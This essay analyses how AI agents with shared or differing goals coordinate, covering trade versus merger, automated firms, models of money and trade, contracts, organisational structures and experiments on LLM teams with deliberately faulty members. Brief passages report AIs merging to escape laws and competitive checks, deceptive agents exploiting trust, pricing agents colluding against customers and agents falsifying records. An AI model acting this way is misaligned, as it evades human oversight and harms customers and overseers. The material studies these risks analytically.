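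Dai claimed too much by including bad equilibria in the list of problems that would disappear. In a bad equilibrium, nobody can improve matters by changing course alone, and this can happen even among agents with the same goal. Suppose two copies contribute 10 to their goal if both use a new data format, 6 if both use the old one and nothing if they differ. If both use the old format, neither should switch alone. They can solve the problem at once by agreeing to switch together, but they still need to exchange a message to do so.

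*Your Left Brain Doesn't Trade With Your Right* makes a broader claim. The essay traces each of four economic institutions to a human limitation and concludes that all four would become vestigial in a unified intelligence. Separating the three jobs of exchange gives a more mixed result:

| Institution | Reason for it, according to the essay | What a shared goal changes |
|---|---|---|
| Money | People cannot directly compare how much they want things | Nobody needs payment; the shared goal itself supplies a common measure of value |
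| Prices | Information about wants and production is scattered | Prices remain useful as messages while the information is scattered |
| Contracts | People cannot directly verify commitments | Nobody gains by cheating, but agents still have to know who will do what |
| Property | Two people cannot use the same thing at once | Ownership can disappear, but something must still decide which job gets a unit of compute |

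On prices, the essay argues that information would not stay scattered. Minds could split and merge, and an AI that had mastered contract law could pass on the relevant weights like a computer file. If this is right, a unified intelligence could coordinate its parts without sending prices between them, as the planner in the compute example could when it knew the value of every job. Resources would still be scarce, so the calculation would still involve shadow prices.

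Patel describes a company on this model in *What fully automated firms will look like*. Google could replace its 30,000 middle managers with copies of one AI chief executive. Together, the copies would have time to check every change to the code and answer every customer. A central copy would send out specialised copies and absorb what they learned through summaries, shared internal representations or direct changes to its weights. Patel expects firms to become much larger, as Coase's theory implies, because no copy would put its own interests before the company's and all could communicate almost perfectly. He is only 25 per cent sure that this roughly describes how such firms would work.

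Even so, Patel expects some trade between firms to continue. General Motors could copy a brilliant engineer, but it would still lack Tesla's self-driving model and the millions of hours of driving data used to train it. When skill is easy to copy, data and designs that belong to one firm become more valuable.

### What copies cannot simply pass on

Readers who replied to *Your Left Brain Doesn't Trade With Your Right* doubted that copies could share knowledge so easily, because a language model's context is limited and pasting in another copy's experience fills it up. One reader agreed that the leading models are best at nearly everything, but noted that they are not best at everything at once, because each task needs its own context.

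Sharing also becomes harder if copies keep learning by changing their weights. Suppose one copy spends a month on tax law and another on shipping. The weight changes that encode tax law in the first may no longer work in the second. The firm could clone the whole tax specialist, but the clone would lack what the other copy learned about shipping. Another reader compared sharing weights to sharing software. Copying a function from another project takes a moment, but adapting it takes a lot of work, and it may contain something harmful.

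The essay's author replied that most of a copy's experience would fit into a summary, because people become competent at most jobs within six months to three years and spend much of that time learning general skills that an AI would already have. That leaves only a small amount of specific knowledge, such as who the customers are and what they want. The two sides ended up disagreeing about whether important new contexts will multiply faster than a model's capacity to absorb them. The author took the success of general models over specialised ones as evidence that they will not, whereas one critic expected them to do so indefinitely.

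Rohin Shah raised a related objection to Dai, based on his own experience of large companies. He had not felt at odds with his employers' aims, but their plans were too large and complex for him to understand easily. He argued that well-meaning agents would have the same trouble if explaining the full plan took too much effort. Dai replied that the firm could then run each division almost like a separate company, with a chief executive who looks for the rare occasions when coordination is worthwhile. The economist Robin Hanson calls this the "divisions" model.

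These objections are strong against the idea that the copies would form one seamless mind, but they do little to show that the copies would need to trade. A tax specialist and a shipping specialist that want the same result can divide their work as Smith's sensor machines did, by describing what they can do. Limited context makes messages and specialisation necessary, but payment becomes useful only if learning different things also leads the copies to want different things.

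### One instruction, several goals

Whether copies share a goal depends on whom or what the goal refers to. An operator might start three copies with the same instruction, "Make your job succeed," but give each a different job. Each copy is then in the same position as the agent that exaggerated its need for compute. Copies told to serve "your client" also have different goals if one bargains for a buyer and another for a seller. By contrast, "Make the three jobs together succeed as far as possible" gives all three copies the same goal.

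Dai's argument meets this condition, because every copy serves the same person. Shah pointed out that it would not hold for a collection of AI services each optimised for a separate task, and Dai agreed. Dai also thought that copies of an AGI could specialise and probably keep their values. Emulated people (software copies of human brains) would find this harder, because picking the best person for each task would bring together people who want different things. Shulman's superorganisms avoid this problem only because their members put the group's goal before their own survival.

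The agents also need good reason to believe that they share a goal. One reader of the essay asked how AIs would verify each other's commitments, since an agent with slightly different aims that learned to deceive could exploit the others' trust. Identical weights are not enough to establish that agents share a goal, so an overseer might keep audits or charges in place even among agents that turn out not to need them.

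### An outside check on the planner

Agents can share a goal and still be wrong about how to reach it. Patel, drawing on the writer Gwern Branwen, argues that a firm's internal planning needs an outer "loss function", a machine learning term he uses for a measure of success that the planner does not control, such as profit and loss. Internal planning can be more efficient in the short run, but it may drift away from what customers want if the firm grows too large.

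Shah and Dai discussed whether a very large firm could provide the check itself. Shah argued that the divisions of one firm survive or fail together and no longer compete with outsiders, so the firm loses the evidence of which companies do a task well. Dai answered that each division could keep separate accounts and the firm could close the divisions that lost money, although it might be hard to judge how much a loss-making division helps the rest. Shah agreed that this was a good point, but he had imagined that each division would become the only supplier of its product, so the firm would have nothing to compare it with. He guessed that the effect was small.

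This is a reason for exchange only with outsiders. The copies inside the firm can keep sharing as long as customers can refuse to buy and competitors can offer something else. If one AGI ran the entire economy, as in Dai's limiting case, people could still refuse a product, but they could not show that another producer would have done better. The goal that all the workers share may also differ from the owners' goal, and Patel notes that the AI managers would know everything about their firm while its shareholders would know roughly what they know now.

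### A simulation with barter, a hub and money

In *Will money still exist in the agentic economy?*, Krishnan and Imas tested several of these arrangements with language-model agents, although their agents did not share a goal. They gave each agent one kind of good and the goal of getting another. Each agent took one action per round and succeeded if it ended up with the good it was meant to get.

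| Arrangement | Result |
|---|---|
| Barter between pairs | Worked with very few agents; success fell below 50 per cent by 8 to 12 agents |
| Central hub without money | Slightly better than barter |
| Credit through IOUs | A few more trades, but no reliable success in larger groups |
| Exchange with money, bids and offers | 100 per cent success, with effort growing in proportion to the number of agents |

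Barter becomes harder in larger groups because two agents can swap directly only if each wants what the other has. If wants are random in a group of eight, the owner of the good an agent wants has a 1 in 7 chance of wanting that agent's good in return. In a group of twelve, the chance is 1 in 11. The agents were able to discuss the benefits of a common currency, but they never turned their IOUs into one. Krishnan and Imas conclude that agents will need people to design institutions for them.

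The simulation is weaker evidence against central planning. If the wants were the same under each arrangement, the perfect score with money proves that everyone could get what they wanted at once. An ordinary program with a list of who had what and who wanted what could have found that solution without money. The hub's poor result therefore probably reflects how this hub and these agents worked, and is little evidence of what a planner can do.

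It is also unclear how much of the success was due to money. In the run with eight agents, prices stayed fixed, so they gave no new information about scarcity. All the messages, 23 in and 23 out, went through a hub, so the most successful arrangement was partly centralised. Krishnan and Imas acknowledge that they assumed an exchange that works perfectly, whereas a real one would have to deal with shortages of cash and unequal computing power.

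Each agent wanted something for itself, so the simulation is about traders. Eight agents with a shared goal would have needed only the list to give each good to whoever wanted it.

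## Would agents with different goals trade, merge or stay apart?

Agents with different goals can usually benefit from one another, even if they all have the same skills. They could do this by trading, or by merging into a single agent that serves a mixture of their goals. Which works better depends largely on how well they can enforce contracts and check each other's designs. Nearly all the evidence is theoretical, and the arguments about merging concern agents that nobody has built.

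### What remains to trade when skills are easy to copy

People often trade because they have different skills. A dentist pays a plumber because learning to fit pipes would take her years. An agent that could get a file of a plumber's skills and load it would not have this reason to pay.

Even if agents could copy each other's skills, other differences would still give them reasons to trade. Two agents may want different things, so that each holds something the other values more. Or they may want the same things but hold them in the wrong proportions. If one agent has land and the other has chips, neither can run a data centre until they make a deal. Location would also still matter, since an agent near a cheap source of power can sell computing time to one far away.

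An agent may know something that others do not, such as where a copper deposit lies. Private information gives its holder something to sell, but it can also prevent sales. A landowner who suspects that the buyer knows of copper under the field will hesitate to accept any price.

### The same division by swap or by merger

Suppose two agents each hold 10 units of compute and 10 units of land. The first values a unit of compute at 3 and a unit of land at 1, while the second values compute at 1 and land at 3. Without trading, each gets 30 + 10 = 40. If the first agent trades all its land for all the second's compute, the first has 20 units of compute, the second has 20 units of land, and each gets 60. Neither agent is more skilled than the other, and the whole gain comes from their different goals.

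Now suppose the two merge into one agent that maximises the sum of their goals. A unit of compute adds 3 to the first goal or 1 to the second, so the merged agent uses all the compute for the first. Likewise, it uses all the land for the second. It reaches the same division by command, without any exchange.

Merging replaces the exchange, but the agents must first agree on how much each goal counts. Let *w* be the weight on the first agent's goal, *U*₁, and 1 − *w* the weight on the second's, *U*₂. The merged agent then maximises

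*w* *U*₁ + (1 − *w*) *U*₂

It uses compute for the first goal if 3*w* > 1 − *w*, or *w* > 1/4. It uses land for the first goal only if *w* > 3(1 − *w*), or *w* > 3/4.

| Weight on the first goal | Compute serves | Land serves | Value to the first agent | Value to the second agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/4 | Second goal | Second goal | 0 | 80 |
| Between 1/4 and 3/4 | First goal | Second goal | 60 | 60 |
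| Above 3/4 | First goal | First goal | 80 | 0 |

Equal weights work here only because both agents measure value on the same scale. Goals have no natural unit, so the first agent could multiply all its numbers by ten without changing its own choices. Maximizing the sum would then give it the land as well, because 10 is more than 3. Each agent would therefore have a reason to exaggerate its values and would want a guarantee of at least the 40 it could get alone.

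Agents that trade must similarly agree on a price. The first agent could demand all the compute and keep up to 6⅔ units of its land without leaving the second worse off than it would be alone. Talks over the split could fail whether the agents trade or merge.

### Dai's case for merging

*Trade or merge?* (Dai, 2008) begins with two companies that want to cooperate. If they trade, they have to bargain and enforce contracts, and they miss some good deals because each knows things that the other does not. If they merge, they avoid some of this but take on more agency costs, which are the losses a firm bears for as long as it exists because its managers and employees pursue their own aims.

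Two AIs could merge by building a third that maximises a weighted average of their goals, then handing over all their information and assets. The third AI would have no aims beyond this average, so the continuing agency costs would disappear. Its makers would only need to check it while building it, which Dai thought much easier than proving what code an existing AI is running. Trading would cost as much as before, so any society of AIs might voluntarily merge into a singleton.

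Some minds might be unable to merge but able to rewrite themselves. They could adopt the same combined goal, with a trusted third party to confirm that each had done so. Dai noted that this process might stop at two blocs, because no third party would be left.

A participant in a later discussion described how two AIs might merge. They would agree on a design, build the new AI where both could monitor it, gradually transfer their resources to it and then shut themselves down. Gradual transfer limits what either could gain by cheating at any one moment. Shutting down is riskier, because an AI that does so first has to rely on the other to follow.

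Dai returned to the idea in *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost* and concluded that merged AIs would not need laws to keep the peace among themselves, so people could not count on such laws to protect them too. Dai also concluded that the ability to merge would be a competitive advantage that some safety measures might remove. For example, a corrigible AI, meaning one that lets people shut it down or change how it works, apparently could not merge with an AI that refused this or accepted it on different terms.

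### Doubts about merging

Several readers doubted that AIs would have goals in a form they could combine. A neural network might encode its goals across many weights, with no separate part to extract and average. Dai replied that AIs might be able to isolate the relevant parts of their networks, and that AIs with separable goals would outcompete the rest because they could merge. This argument depends on separable goals not making an AI much less capable, which nobody has shown. Nobody can inspect such a part in current models, so even a single check during construction would be very demanding. Copies that serve one person could coordinate without explicit goals, as Dai noted, but they already share a goal.

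Another reader pointed out that one goal might turn out to be much easier to achieve than the other. Suppose the two agents merge with equal weights, and then someone discovers a technique that makes every unit ten times as useful for the first goal. A unit of land is now worth 10 to the first goal and still 3 to the second. The merged agent switches the land to the first goal, and the value to the second goal falls from 60 to 0. If the agents had swapped instead, the second agent would still own its land and keep its value of 60.

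Disagreements about facts cause another problem. Suppose the first agent thinks a new chip design has an 80 per cent chance of working, while the second puts the chance at 10 per cent. In Dai's version, the merged AI averages the agents' beliefs as well as their goals, and would divide the land and compute as before. But both agents would prefer a bet in which the first gets everything if the design works and the second gets everything if it fails. The first expects 0.8 × 80 = 64 and the second expects 0.9 × 80 = 72, both more than 60. Averaging their beliefs therefore rules out a deal that both agents want, although the deal would leave one of them with nothing.

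Some people also doubt that AIs would coordinate well in general. An agent that can copy itself to any computer in the world may find it easier than a person with one body to break an agreement and escape punishment. AIs may also differ from each other far more than people do, which would make it harder for them to predict each other. Robin Hanson, in *Why Not Wait On AI Risk*, finds it quite implausible that all AGIs would naturally merge into a single system and so escape the checks that competition provides. Others expect AIs to get better at coordinating gradually, so that people would see power becoming concentrated well before any complete merger.

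Dai also assumed that the cost of trading would stay the same. Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* observes that people now miss many trades that would benefit both sides, and considers how new tools could help them coordinate. If AI made contracts much cheaper to negotiate and enforce, agents could secure most of the gain without giving up their separate goals. Merging is also hard to reverse, whereas a trader that regrets one deal can refuse the next. Ending continuing agency costs would be a real advantage of merging, but Dai's argument does not establish that it would outweigh the risks of a permanent agreement.

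### A model in which better products go unsold

Agents that stay separate might also fail to trade. *Artificial Superintelligence May be Useless* (Cai, Lu and colleagues, 2026) models an economy in which human or artificial agents choose what share of their money to spend on their own products and on other agents' products. These shares and the total amount of money stay fixed for ever, and each agent tries to maximise its average benefit in the very long run.

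With two agents, let A spend a share *p* of its money on B's products and the rest on its own. A dollar gives A a benefit of *b* if it buys from B and *a* if it buys from itself. B spends a share *q* of its money on A's products. In the long run, A holds *q*/(*p* + *q*) of all the money, so the more it buys from B, the less it holds. Its average benefit per round is

*V*(A) = *q*[*pb* + (1 − *p*)*a*] / (*p* + *q*)

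Buying more from B raises this only if *q*(*b* − *a*) is greater than *a*. Since *q* cannot exceed 1, A has no reason to buy if *b* is less than 2*a*. The same reasoning applies to B. Purchases therefore occur in equilibrium only if each agent can at least double its benefit per dollar by buying from the other.

The condition arises because a dollar that A spends on its own products stays with A, while a dollar it spends on B's products returns only when B buys something. Suppose each agent gets 1 per dollar from its own products and 1.5 from the other's, and they start with half the money each:

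| | B buys only from A | B buys only from itself |
|---|---|---|
| **A buys only from B** | 0.75 each | A gets 0, B gets 1 |
| **A buys only from itself** | A gets 1, B gets 0 | 0.5 each |

Both agents do better if they buy from each other than if neither does. Yet whatever B does, A gets more by buying only from itself, and the same holds for B, so this is a prisoner's dilemma. If the other agent's products gave 3 per dollar, mutual buying would bring each agent 1.5, more than the 1 it could get by keeping all the money. Trade could then continue, but it might never start, because neither agent buying from the other would also remain an equilibrium.

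When both agents can more than double their benefit, there is also an equilibrium in which each buys partly from the other. With a benefit of 3, each spends half its money on the other's products. This balance is fragile because if B spends slightly more than half on A's products, A does best to buy only from B, and if B spends slightly less, A does best to buy nothing from B.

The result depends heavily on two assumptions. The first is that spending shares are permanent, so B keeps buying from A even if A never buys anything back. If B could stop when A stopped, A could not drain B's money. The second is that the benefit per dollar is constant, whereas in an ordinary market prices would adjust. Under this assumption, an agent that collects all the money can produce twice as much for itself as when it held half, even though it has gained no land or machines.

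The earlier swap of land for compute shows how much these assumptions matter. It raises each side's total by only half, but both sides gain because they exchange the goods at the same time and neither has to wait for money to return. The model is more persuasive as a warning about markets where money or customers flow in one direction than as a general reason to expect no trade.

Cai and colleagues extend the model to larger groups, where it matters who buys from whom. In one example, Agent 1 gets 9.8 units of value per dollar spent with Agent 2 and only 1 per dollar spent with Agent 3. But Agent 2 spends 1 per cent of its money on Agent 1's products, while Agent 3 spends half. Agent 1 ends up with about 3 per cent of the money if it buys only from Agent 2, and 27 per cent if it buys only from Agent 3. Buying only from Agent 3 is slightly better for Agent 1, giving it about 0.274 units of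 value per round against 0.271.

Circular trade can also break down. Suppose three agents each value the others' products equally and get no benefit from their own. Agent 1 buys from Agent 2, Agent 2 from Agent 3 and Agent 3 from Agent 1, which gives each a benefit of one third. If Agent 1 starts buying from Agent 3 instead, Agents 1 and 3 end up with all the money, and Agent 1's benefit rises to one half.

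The title of the paper comes from a case with two strong agents and two weak ones, where the weak pair represents people. Every buyer gets more per dollar from either strong agent than from either weak one. A strong agent therefore does better buying from itself than from the weak pair, and a weak agent that bought from the strong pair would eventually lose all its money, so the two groups never trade in equilibrium. This result assumes that weak sellers cannot cut their prices enough to match what a dollar buys from the strong pair. Cai and colleagues list several cases for future work, including a growing money supply and agents that give more weight to short-term benefits.

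### Contracts, liability and the boundaries of firms

Contracts could stop an agent from taking its partner's money and buying nothing in return. Hadfield and Koh cite work in which programs that learn from rewards cooperated better once they could write formal contracts. They add that human firms also rely on informal agreements that no court enforces. These agreements last because both sides value the future relationship, and payments help them adjust when circumstances change. An agent trained only to maximise the number of customers it serves may gain nothing from a payment. Hadfield and Koh therefore ask what kind of money or record-keeping would give artificial agents a similar reason to cooperate.

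Enforcing a contract also requires someone to sue. One option is to register each agent to a person or company that is legally accountable for everything the agent does. But the law seldom holds people liable for actions they could neither foresee nor prevent, and it limits an employer's liability to what falls within a representative's authority. An instruction such as "go make $1 million" leaves the agent's authority very unclear.

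The other option is to treat an agent somewhat like a corporation. It could sue and be sued in its own name, and it would hold assets that a court could seize. Separate assets would then be useful even to an agent with no interest in wealth, because they would give its trading partners some security. Merging would complicate both options. If agents from two companies pooled their goals and assets, the companies would have to agree on who was responsible for the new agent, and existing creditors would need a claim on its assets.

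Records of past behaviour could also support trade by letting agents avoid partners that broke earlier contracts. But Hadfield and Koh note that permanent records are not always best. They could lead everyone to deal with the same few agents with long, favourable histories, and one accidental breach could exclude an agent for good. Agents might also erase or falsify records if the system storing them was weak.

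These costs affect the boundaries between firms. Hadfield and Koh describe a model in which firms can merge to combine their capabilities or split to divide them. In this model, as AI lowers the cost of organising a firm, the economy shifts suddenly from many specialised firms to a few large ones that operate in many industries. Learning could also favour large firms, because agents generate data as they work and a firm can copy any resulting improvement to all its other agents.

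The law also helps preserve differences in skill between firms. A company can copy its own model freely, but trade secrets and confidentiality agreements stop competitors from doing so. As long as this protection works, a firm may have to buy a skill that would cost almost nothing to copy. Hadfield and Koh argue that governments will need access to some of these secrets, because they cannot properly evaluate a large model without knowing its training data and methods. Giving regulators access would not necessarily reveal the secrets to competitors.

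Separate firms can also coordinate without a contract or a merger. Hadfield and Koh report that independent pricing programs have learned to keep prices above the competitive level, in experiments and in real markets. The sellers' agents gain at their customers' expense while their owners remain separate, so the agents may coordinate more closely than the number of firms suggests.

### Trade and command across great distances

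In *Life 3.0*, the physicist Max Tegmark (2017) considers superintelligent communities that are very far apart. He argues that life at the limits of technology would mainly need matter made of atoms or their constituents, which it could rearrange into power plants, computers or anything else. According to SuperSummary's study guide to the book, he concludes that only information would be worth sending over long distances. A community could receive the design of a machine and build it from local material, so it would have no reason to import the machine.

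Freitas (1979), in *Xenology*, rejects the common claim that freight between stars would cost too much for anything except knowledge to be worth trading. This challenges arguments based on transport costs, but Tegmark's argument would hold even if transport were fairly cheap, because it depends on whether advanced communities could make everything locally. They might still import an object they valued for its history, for example, because a perfect copy would not have the same history.

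Distant communities would trade information slowly. If they were ten light years apart, an offer would take ten years to arrive, the reply another ten and the information ten more. A buyer also cannot fully judge a discovery before receiving it or return the knowledge afterwards. The communities might therefore share discoveries freely, or send them in stages and continue only if the other side did the same.

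Signal delay also limits command between stars, far more than it already does for a vehicle on Mars. Light takes more than four years to travel between the Sun and the nearest other star, so an order sent from here in response to a report from there would arrive more than eight years after the events reported. On Earth, a signal can reach the other side of the planet in a fraction of a second. In *Life 3.0*, Tegmark sees a historical trend towards coordination over ever larger distances, and thinks technology is now advanced enough for a world with a single power at the top to be stable.

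He also argues that a hierarchy is stable only if its lower levels benefit from staying in it. A distant colony that could make everything from local matter would need little from the centre except information. The centre could reward obedience with new discoveries, but only while it kept making discoveries that the colony could not make itself.

If the founders sent out copies of themselves, or agents that had already merged their goals, each colony could pursue the shared goals without constant orders. The founders would still have no quick way to find out whether a colony's goals had changed, and at the greatest distances they might never find out. Tegmark notes that dark energy, which accelerates the expansion of space, could prevent civilisations from ever coming into contact, so they could neither trade nor merge.

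## What does each structure cost in messages, delay and breakdowns?

Even when agents want the same thing and run in the same data centre, they have to send messages to coordinate, wait for replies, and lose work when one of them fails. A hierarchy can operate with few channels but depends heavily on a few agents, whereas a decentralised arrangement can work around a failed agent but usually needs many more messages. The evidence comes from formal models of the 1980s, which draw on the history of American firms, and from experiments in 2024 with small teams of language models.

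### Channels, delay and distortion

A group of *n* agents has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so 100 agents can have at most 4,950 channels between them. A tree, in which every agent except the one at the top has exactly one superior, needs only 99. For 1,000 agents, the figures are 499,500 and 999. Few communities would use every channel, though. Agents that coordinate through a shared notice board need only one channel each, to the board.

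The tree saves messages but puts a heavy load on the agents near the top. Suppose one agent supervises the other 99 directly, and each sends it an hourly report that takes a minute to read. The supervisor would need 99 minutes to read each hour's reports. If no agent has more than ten subordinates, the top agent reads only ten reports an hour, but the tree needs two levels below it. With a limit of three subordinates, it needs four. If a message takes a minute to pass one level, a report from the bottom and the reply to it take four minutes in total with the limit of ten and eight with the limit of three. There is also only one route between any two agents, so a supervisor that fails cuts off every agent below it from the rest of the tree.

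Messages can also change on the way. If each level passes an order on correctly 95 per cent of the time, and no level repairs another's mistakes, the order has a 0.95⁵, or about 77 per cent, chance of passing through five levels correctly. Software can forward an order word for word, so artificial agents can relay it without losing anything. Errors are more likely when a supervisor turns a broad order into narrower ones or condenses ten reports into one. Forwarding every report in full would avoid the errors from condensing but overload the top again.

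Repetition helps if mistakes are independent. If three agents at each level interpret the order and go with the majority reading, each level is right at least 99.3 per cent of the time, and the order gets through five levels correctly 96 per cent of the time. This triples the work, and three copies of one model may well misread the order in the same way.

### Malone's four structures

In *A Formal Model of Organizational Structure* (1986), Malone compared hierarchies and markets by who decides which tasks a product needs and which worker, human or machine, does each one. He published the model in *Modeling Coordination in Organizations and Markets* (1987). Malone and Stephen Smith applied the same comparison to both firms and computer systems in *Modeling the Performance of Organizational Structures* (1988).

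Malone used an imaginary version of General Motors to illustrate the four structures:

| Structure | Who chooses the tasks? | Who chooses the worker? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product hierarchy | A manager for each product | No choice needed, since each product has its own workers | Chevrolet's engineers design only Chevrolets |
| Functional hierarchy | One executive office for all products | A manager for each type of work | One engineering department designs every car |
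| Centralised market | A separate contractor for each product | A broker for each type of work | A broker finds the best available engineering firm |
| Decentralised market | A separate contractor for each product | The same contractor, after asking every supplier for a bid | Each contractor approaches all the engineering firms itself |

The formulas depend on who sends messages to whom, not on who owns what. A cooperative community whose members announce tasks and reply with offers therefore gets the same figures for messages, delay and breakdowns as a decentralised market, even if its members don't pay each other.

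Malone ranked the structures on three kinds of cost. Production costs cover the workers' capacity and the delay in finishing tasks. Coordination costs cover links and messages. Vulnerability costs are the expected losses from failures before the organisation adapts.

| Structure | Production costs | Coordination costs | Vulnerability costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product hierarchy | Highest | Lowest | Above the decentralised market; otherwise undetermined |
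| Functional hierarchy | Lower | Second lowest | Above both markets |
| Centralised market | Lower | Second highest | Between the decentralised market and the functional hierarchy |
| Decentralised market | Lower | Highest | Lowest |

The last three structures tie on production costs because all of them share workers among products.

### Why sharing workers saves capacity

The production ranking follows from a calculation that Malone took from earlier work by Baligh and Richartz. It assumes that tasks arrive at random, at an average rate of *r* per hour for each worker. A worker that can complete *s* tasks per hour costs *cs* per hour, and each task costs *d* for every hour it remains unfinished.

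In a product hierarchy, each worker serves one product and has its own queue. Queueing theory gives an average of *r*/(*s* − *r*) unfinished tasks, so the hourly cost per worker is

*cs* + *dr*/(*s* − *r*)

A faster worker costs more but leaves fewer tasks waiting. The total is lowest at *s* = *r* + √(*dr*/*c*), where it comes to

*cr* + 2√(*cdr*)

Now let a large number of workers share all the tasks. A new task almost always finds a free worker, so the only unfinished tasks are those in progress, an average of *r*/*s* per worker. The hourly cost becomes

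*cs* + *dr*/*s*

This is lowest at a speed of *s* = √(*dr*/*c*), where it equals 2√(*cdr*). Sharing therefore saves *cr* per worker. The formula is exact only in the limit of very large groups, and it applies only if this speed is greater than *r*, since otherwise tasks would pile up.

If *r* = 1, *c* = 1 and *d* = 4, a worker with its own queue should have a speed of 3 and costs 5 per hour, while a worker in a shared pool needs a speed of only 2 and costs 4. The average task takes half an hour either way, so the whole saving comes from having less idle capacity.

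### Counting messages and failures

Sharing workers between products requires more communication. Consider ten products and ten workers who all do the same type of work. In a product hierarchy, a manager assigns a task and receives a report, so each task takes two messages. In a functional hierarchy or a centralised market, the order and the report each pass through an intermediary, so each task takes four. In a decentralised market, a contractor sends ten requests, receives ten bids, assigns the task and receives a report, for a total of 22 messages.

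To compare failures, suppose that reassigning a failed worker's task causes a loss of 1, stopping one product a loss of 10, and stopping all ten at once a loss of 150. Each worker fails on 1 per cent of days. The second-to-last column shows the expected daily loss if coordinators (managers, contractors, brokers and the executive office) fail as often as workers, and the last column shows it if they fail a tenth as often.

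| Structure | Links | Messages per task | Loss if coordinators fail as often as workers | Loss if they fail a tenth as often |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product hierarchy | 10 | 2 | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| Functional hierarchy | 11 | 4 | 3.1 | 0.4 |
| Centralised market | 20 | 4 | 2.6 | 0.35 |
| Decentralised market | 100 | 22 | 1.1 | 0.2 |

The product hierarchy moves from second best to worst. When one of its workers fails, a whole product stops because nobody else can take over the task. The functional hierarchy loses most when its managers fail. Malone therefore could not say in general which of the two is more vulnerable. *Note—Modeling Coordination in Organizations and Markets*, a later reply to his article, proposed a broader measure that also counts the opportunities an organisation misses when its structure keeps it from adjusting to a changed market.

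Malone tested the model against American business history. As railways enlarged markets, the cost of coordinating many small firms rose fastest, and large functional hierarchies replaced some of them. Product hierarchies later largely replaced the functional ones. In one sample of firms, the share with a functional structure fell from about 60 per cent in 1950 to 10 per cent in 1970, while the share with a product structure rose from about 20 to 75 per cent. Malone argued that production had become much more efficient but coordination had not, so firms accepted some idle capacity to save on messages. This explanation fits the history, but he devised it after the events. Some historians attributed the same change to overloaded executives.

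### Cheap messages and replaceable agents

Malone expected computers to reduce coordination costs and so lead firms back through the same stages. Firms that cared most about production costs would return to functional hierarchies, and those that needed flexibility would become more like decentralised markets. If links and messages cost nothing, no other structure in his ranking would beat the decentralised market, because it has the lowest vulnerability costs and ties for the lowest production costs.

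However, while sending messages takes artificial agents almost no resources, reading them takes computing time and fills a limited context. If 100 agents could do a task, asking all of them for bids would take 202 messages, and 99 of the bids would be unsuccessful. A decentralised group can avoid much of this work by asking only a few agents, at the risk of missing the best one.

More capable agents could also make practical a fifth structure, which Malone called a fully centralised hierarchy. One manager chooses every task and who does it. This structure shares workers among products, as a functional hierarchy does, but needs no more links or messages than a product hierarchy. Malone suspected it was rare because no person could make so many decisions. With ten products each requiring 100 tasks a day, the single manager would make 2,000 decisions a day, against 200 for each manager in a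 product hierarchy. An artificial agent might handle that load, but production would stop whenever it failed.

If an operator can replace a failed worker with a copy within moments, the failure no longer stops work on a product. In the example above, where all agents fail equally often, the product hierarchy's expected loss falls from 2.0 to 1.1, the same as in the decentralised market. The operator can also pause idle agents and use their hardware elsewhere, so giving each product its own workers wastes less capacity.

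Decentralised markets therefore become more attractive as messages cost less, and product hierarchies do so as agents become easier to replace. If both changes went far enough, the four structures would cost nearly the same, and the choice between them would depend on things the model leaves out, such as conflicting goals. Replacing a failed agent also helps only if somebody notices the failure. A language-model agent can hand in a wrong answer that looks right, and other agents may build on it.

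### Teams with a faulty member

In *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) tested how well teams of language models cope with such mistakes. They compared three structures, using two existing systems for each, and made one member of each team faulty without telling the others.

The researchers introduced errors in two ways. In the first, a language model rewrote an agent's instructions so that the agent kept its role but made mistakes that were hard to notice. In the second, the agent worked normally, but a program replaced some lines of its messages with wrong ones, by default a fifth of the lines in every message. The teams ran on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, both now well out of date. Their tasks were 164 programming problems, 50 arithmetic questions with hidden traps, 100 translations and 80 comparisons of chatbot answers.

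| Structure | How messages travel | Systems and team sizes | Average fall in performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | One way along a chain | MetaGPT (5), Self-collaboration (3) | 23.7% |
| Flat | Both ways between members | Camel (2), SPP (2 to 5) | 10.5% |
| Hierarchical | One-way and two-way messages, with an agent at a higher level | MAD (3), AgentVerse (4) | 5.5% |

The order was the same for both models and both kinds of error. But the size of the advantage is uncertain because the paper's figures for the hierarchical teams do not match. Its main results give a fall of 5.5 per cent, while its conclusion gives falls of 12.1 and 9.2 per cent under the two methods.

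It is also unclear how much of the advantage came from hierarchy. Huang and colleagues attribute it to a higher-level agent that sees several versions of an answer. In MAD, for example, two debaters work on the same problem and a judge decides. A community could get the same benefit if its members worked separately and then compared results. Team size also differed, and in Camel the one faulty agent was half the team.

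In these tests, the faulty member always did the work and never assigned it. Huang and colleagues separately made the task-givers faulty in Camel and MetaGPT, and this did more damage. Camel scored 29.3 on the programming problems with a faulty worker and 25.3 with a faulty task-giver, while MetaGPT scored 26.8 and 22.0. As in Malone's model, a fault tends to do more damage higher up. The researchers did not report the same comparison for the hierarchical teams, so the 5.5 per cent figure measures how well a sound judge handles a bad debater and is little evidence of the effect of a bad judge.

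Better checking made up for most of the weakness of the linear structure. Self-collaboration, a chain of three agents, scored 76.2 on the programming problems when no agent was faulty and 43.3 when one had faulty instructions. Huang and colleagues then told every agent to challenge the work it received and added an inspector that corrected messages between agents. The score rose to 75.0, recovering about 96 per cent of the loss. The inspector adds a central point, but agents of equal rank can also challenge each other's work. More discussion alone did not seem to help. After the researchers injected errors into Camel's messages, its conversations averaged 11.6 rounds on problems it failed and 8.9 on those it solved.

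These results cover small teams with a single fault. Kim and others have since studied how errors amplify in different structures, and Dochkina has studied what happens when agents drop out.

### Why identical copies fail together

Having no single point of failure makes a decentralised system more robust when failures have separate causes, such as a power cut at one site. But if every agent runs on the same weights, a flaw in those weights is present at every site.

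Suppose each agent gives a wrong answer in 10 per cent of cases, and a group decides by majority vote. The table shows how often the group is wrong if the agents' errors are independent, and if half or all of each agent's errors come from a flaw that affects every agent at once.

| Number of agents | Independent errors | Half from a shared flaw | All from a shared flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
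| 3 | 2.8% | 5.8% | 10% |
| 11 | 0.03% | 5.0% | 10% |

Eleven agents almost never go wrong together if their errors are independent, but if half of their errors come from a shared flaw, adding agents cannot bring the error rate below 5 per cent.

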